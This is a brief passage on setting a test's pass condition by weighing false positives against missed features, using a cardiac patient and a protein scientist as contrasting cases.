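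The pass condition then depends on how harmful false positives and missed features would be. For the cardiac patient Subhash and colleagues describe, even a few false positives should count as a failure, while a test for their protein scientist should penalise missed features more heavily. If the team can't say which error would be worse, it should talk to the users before building the test.
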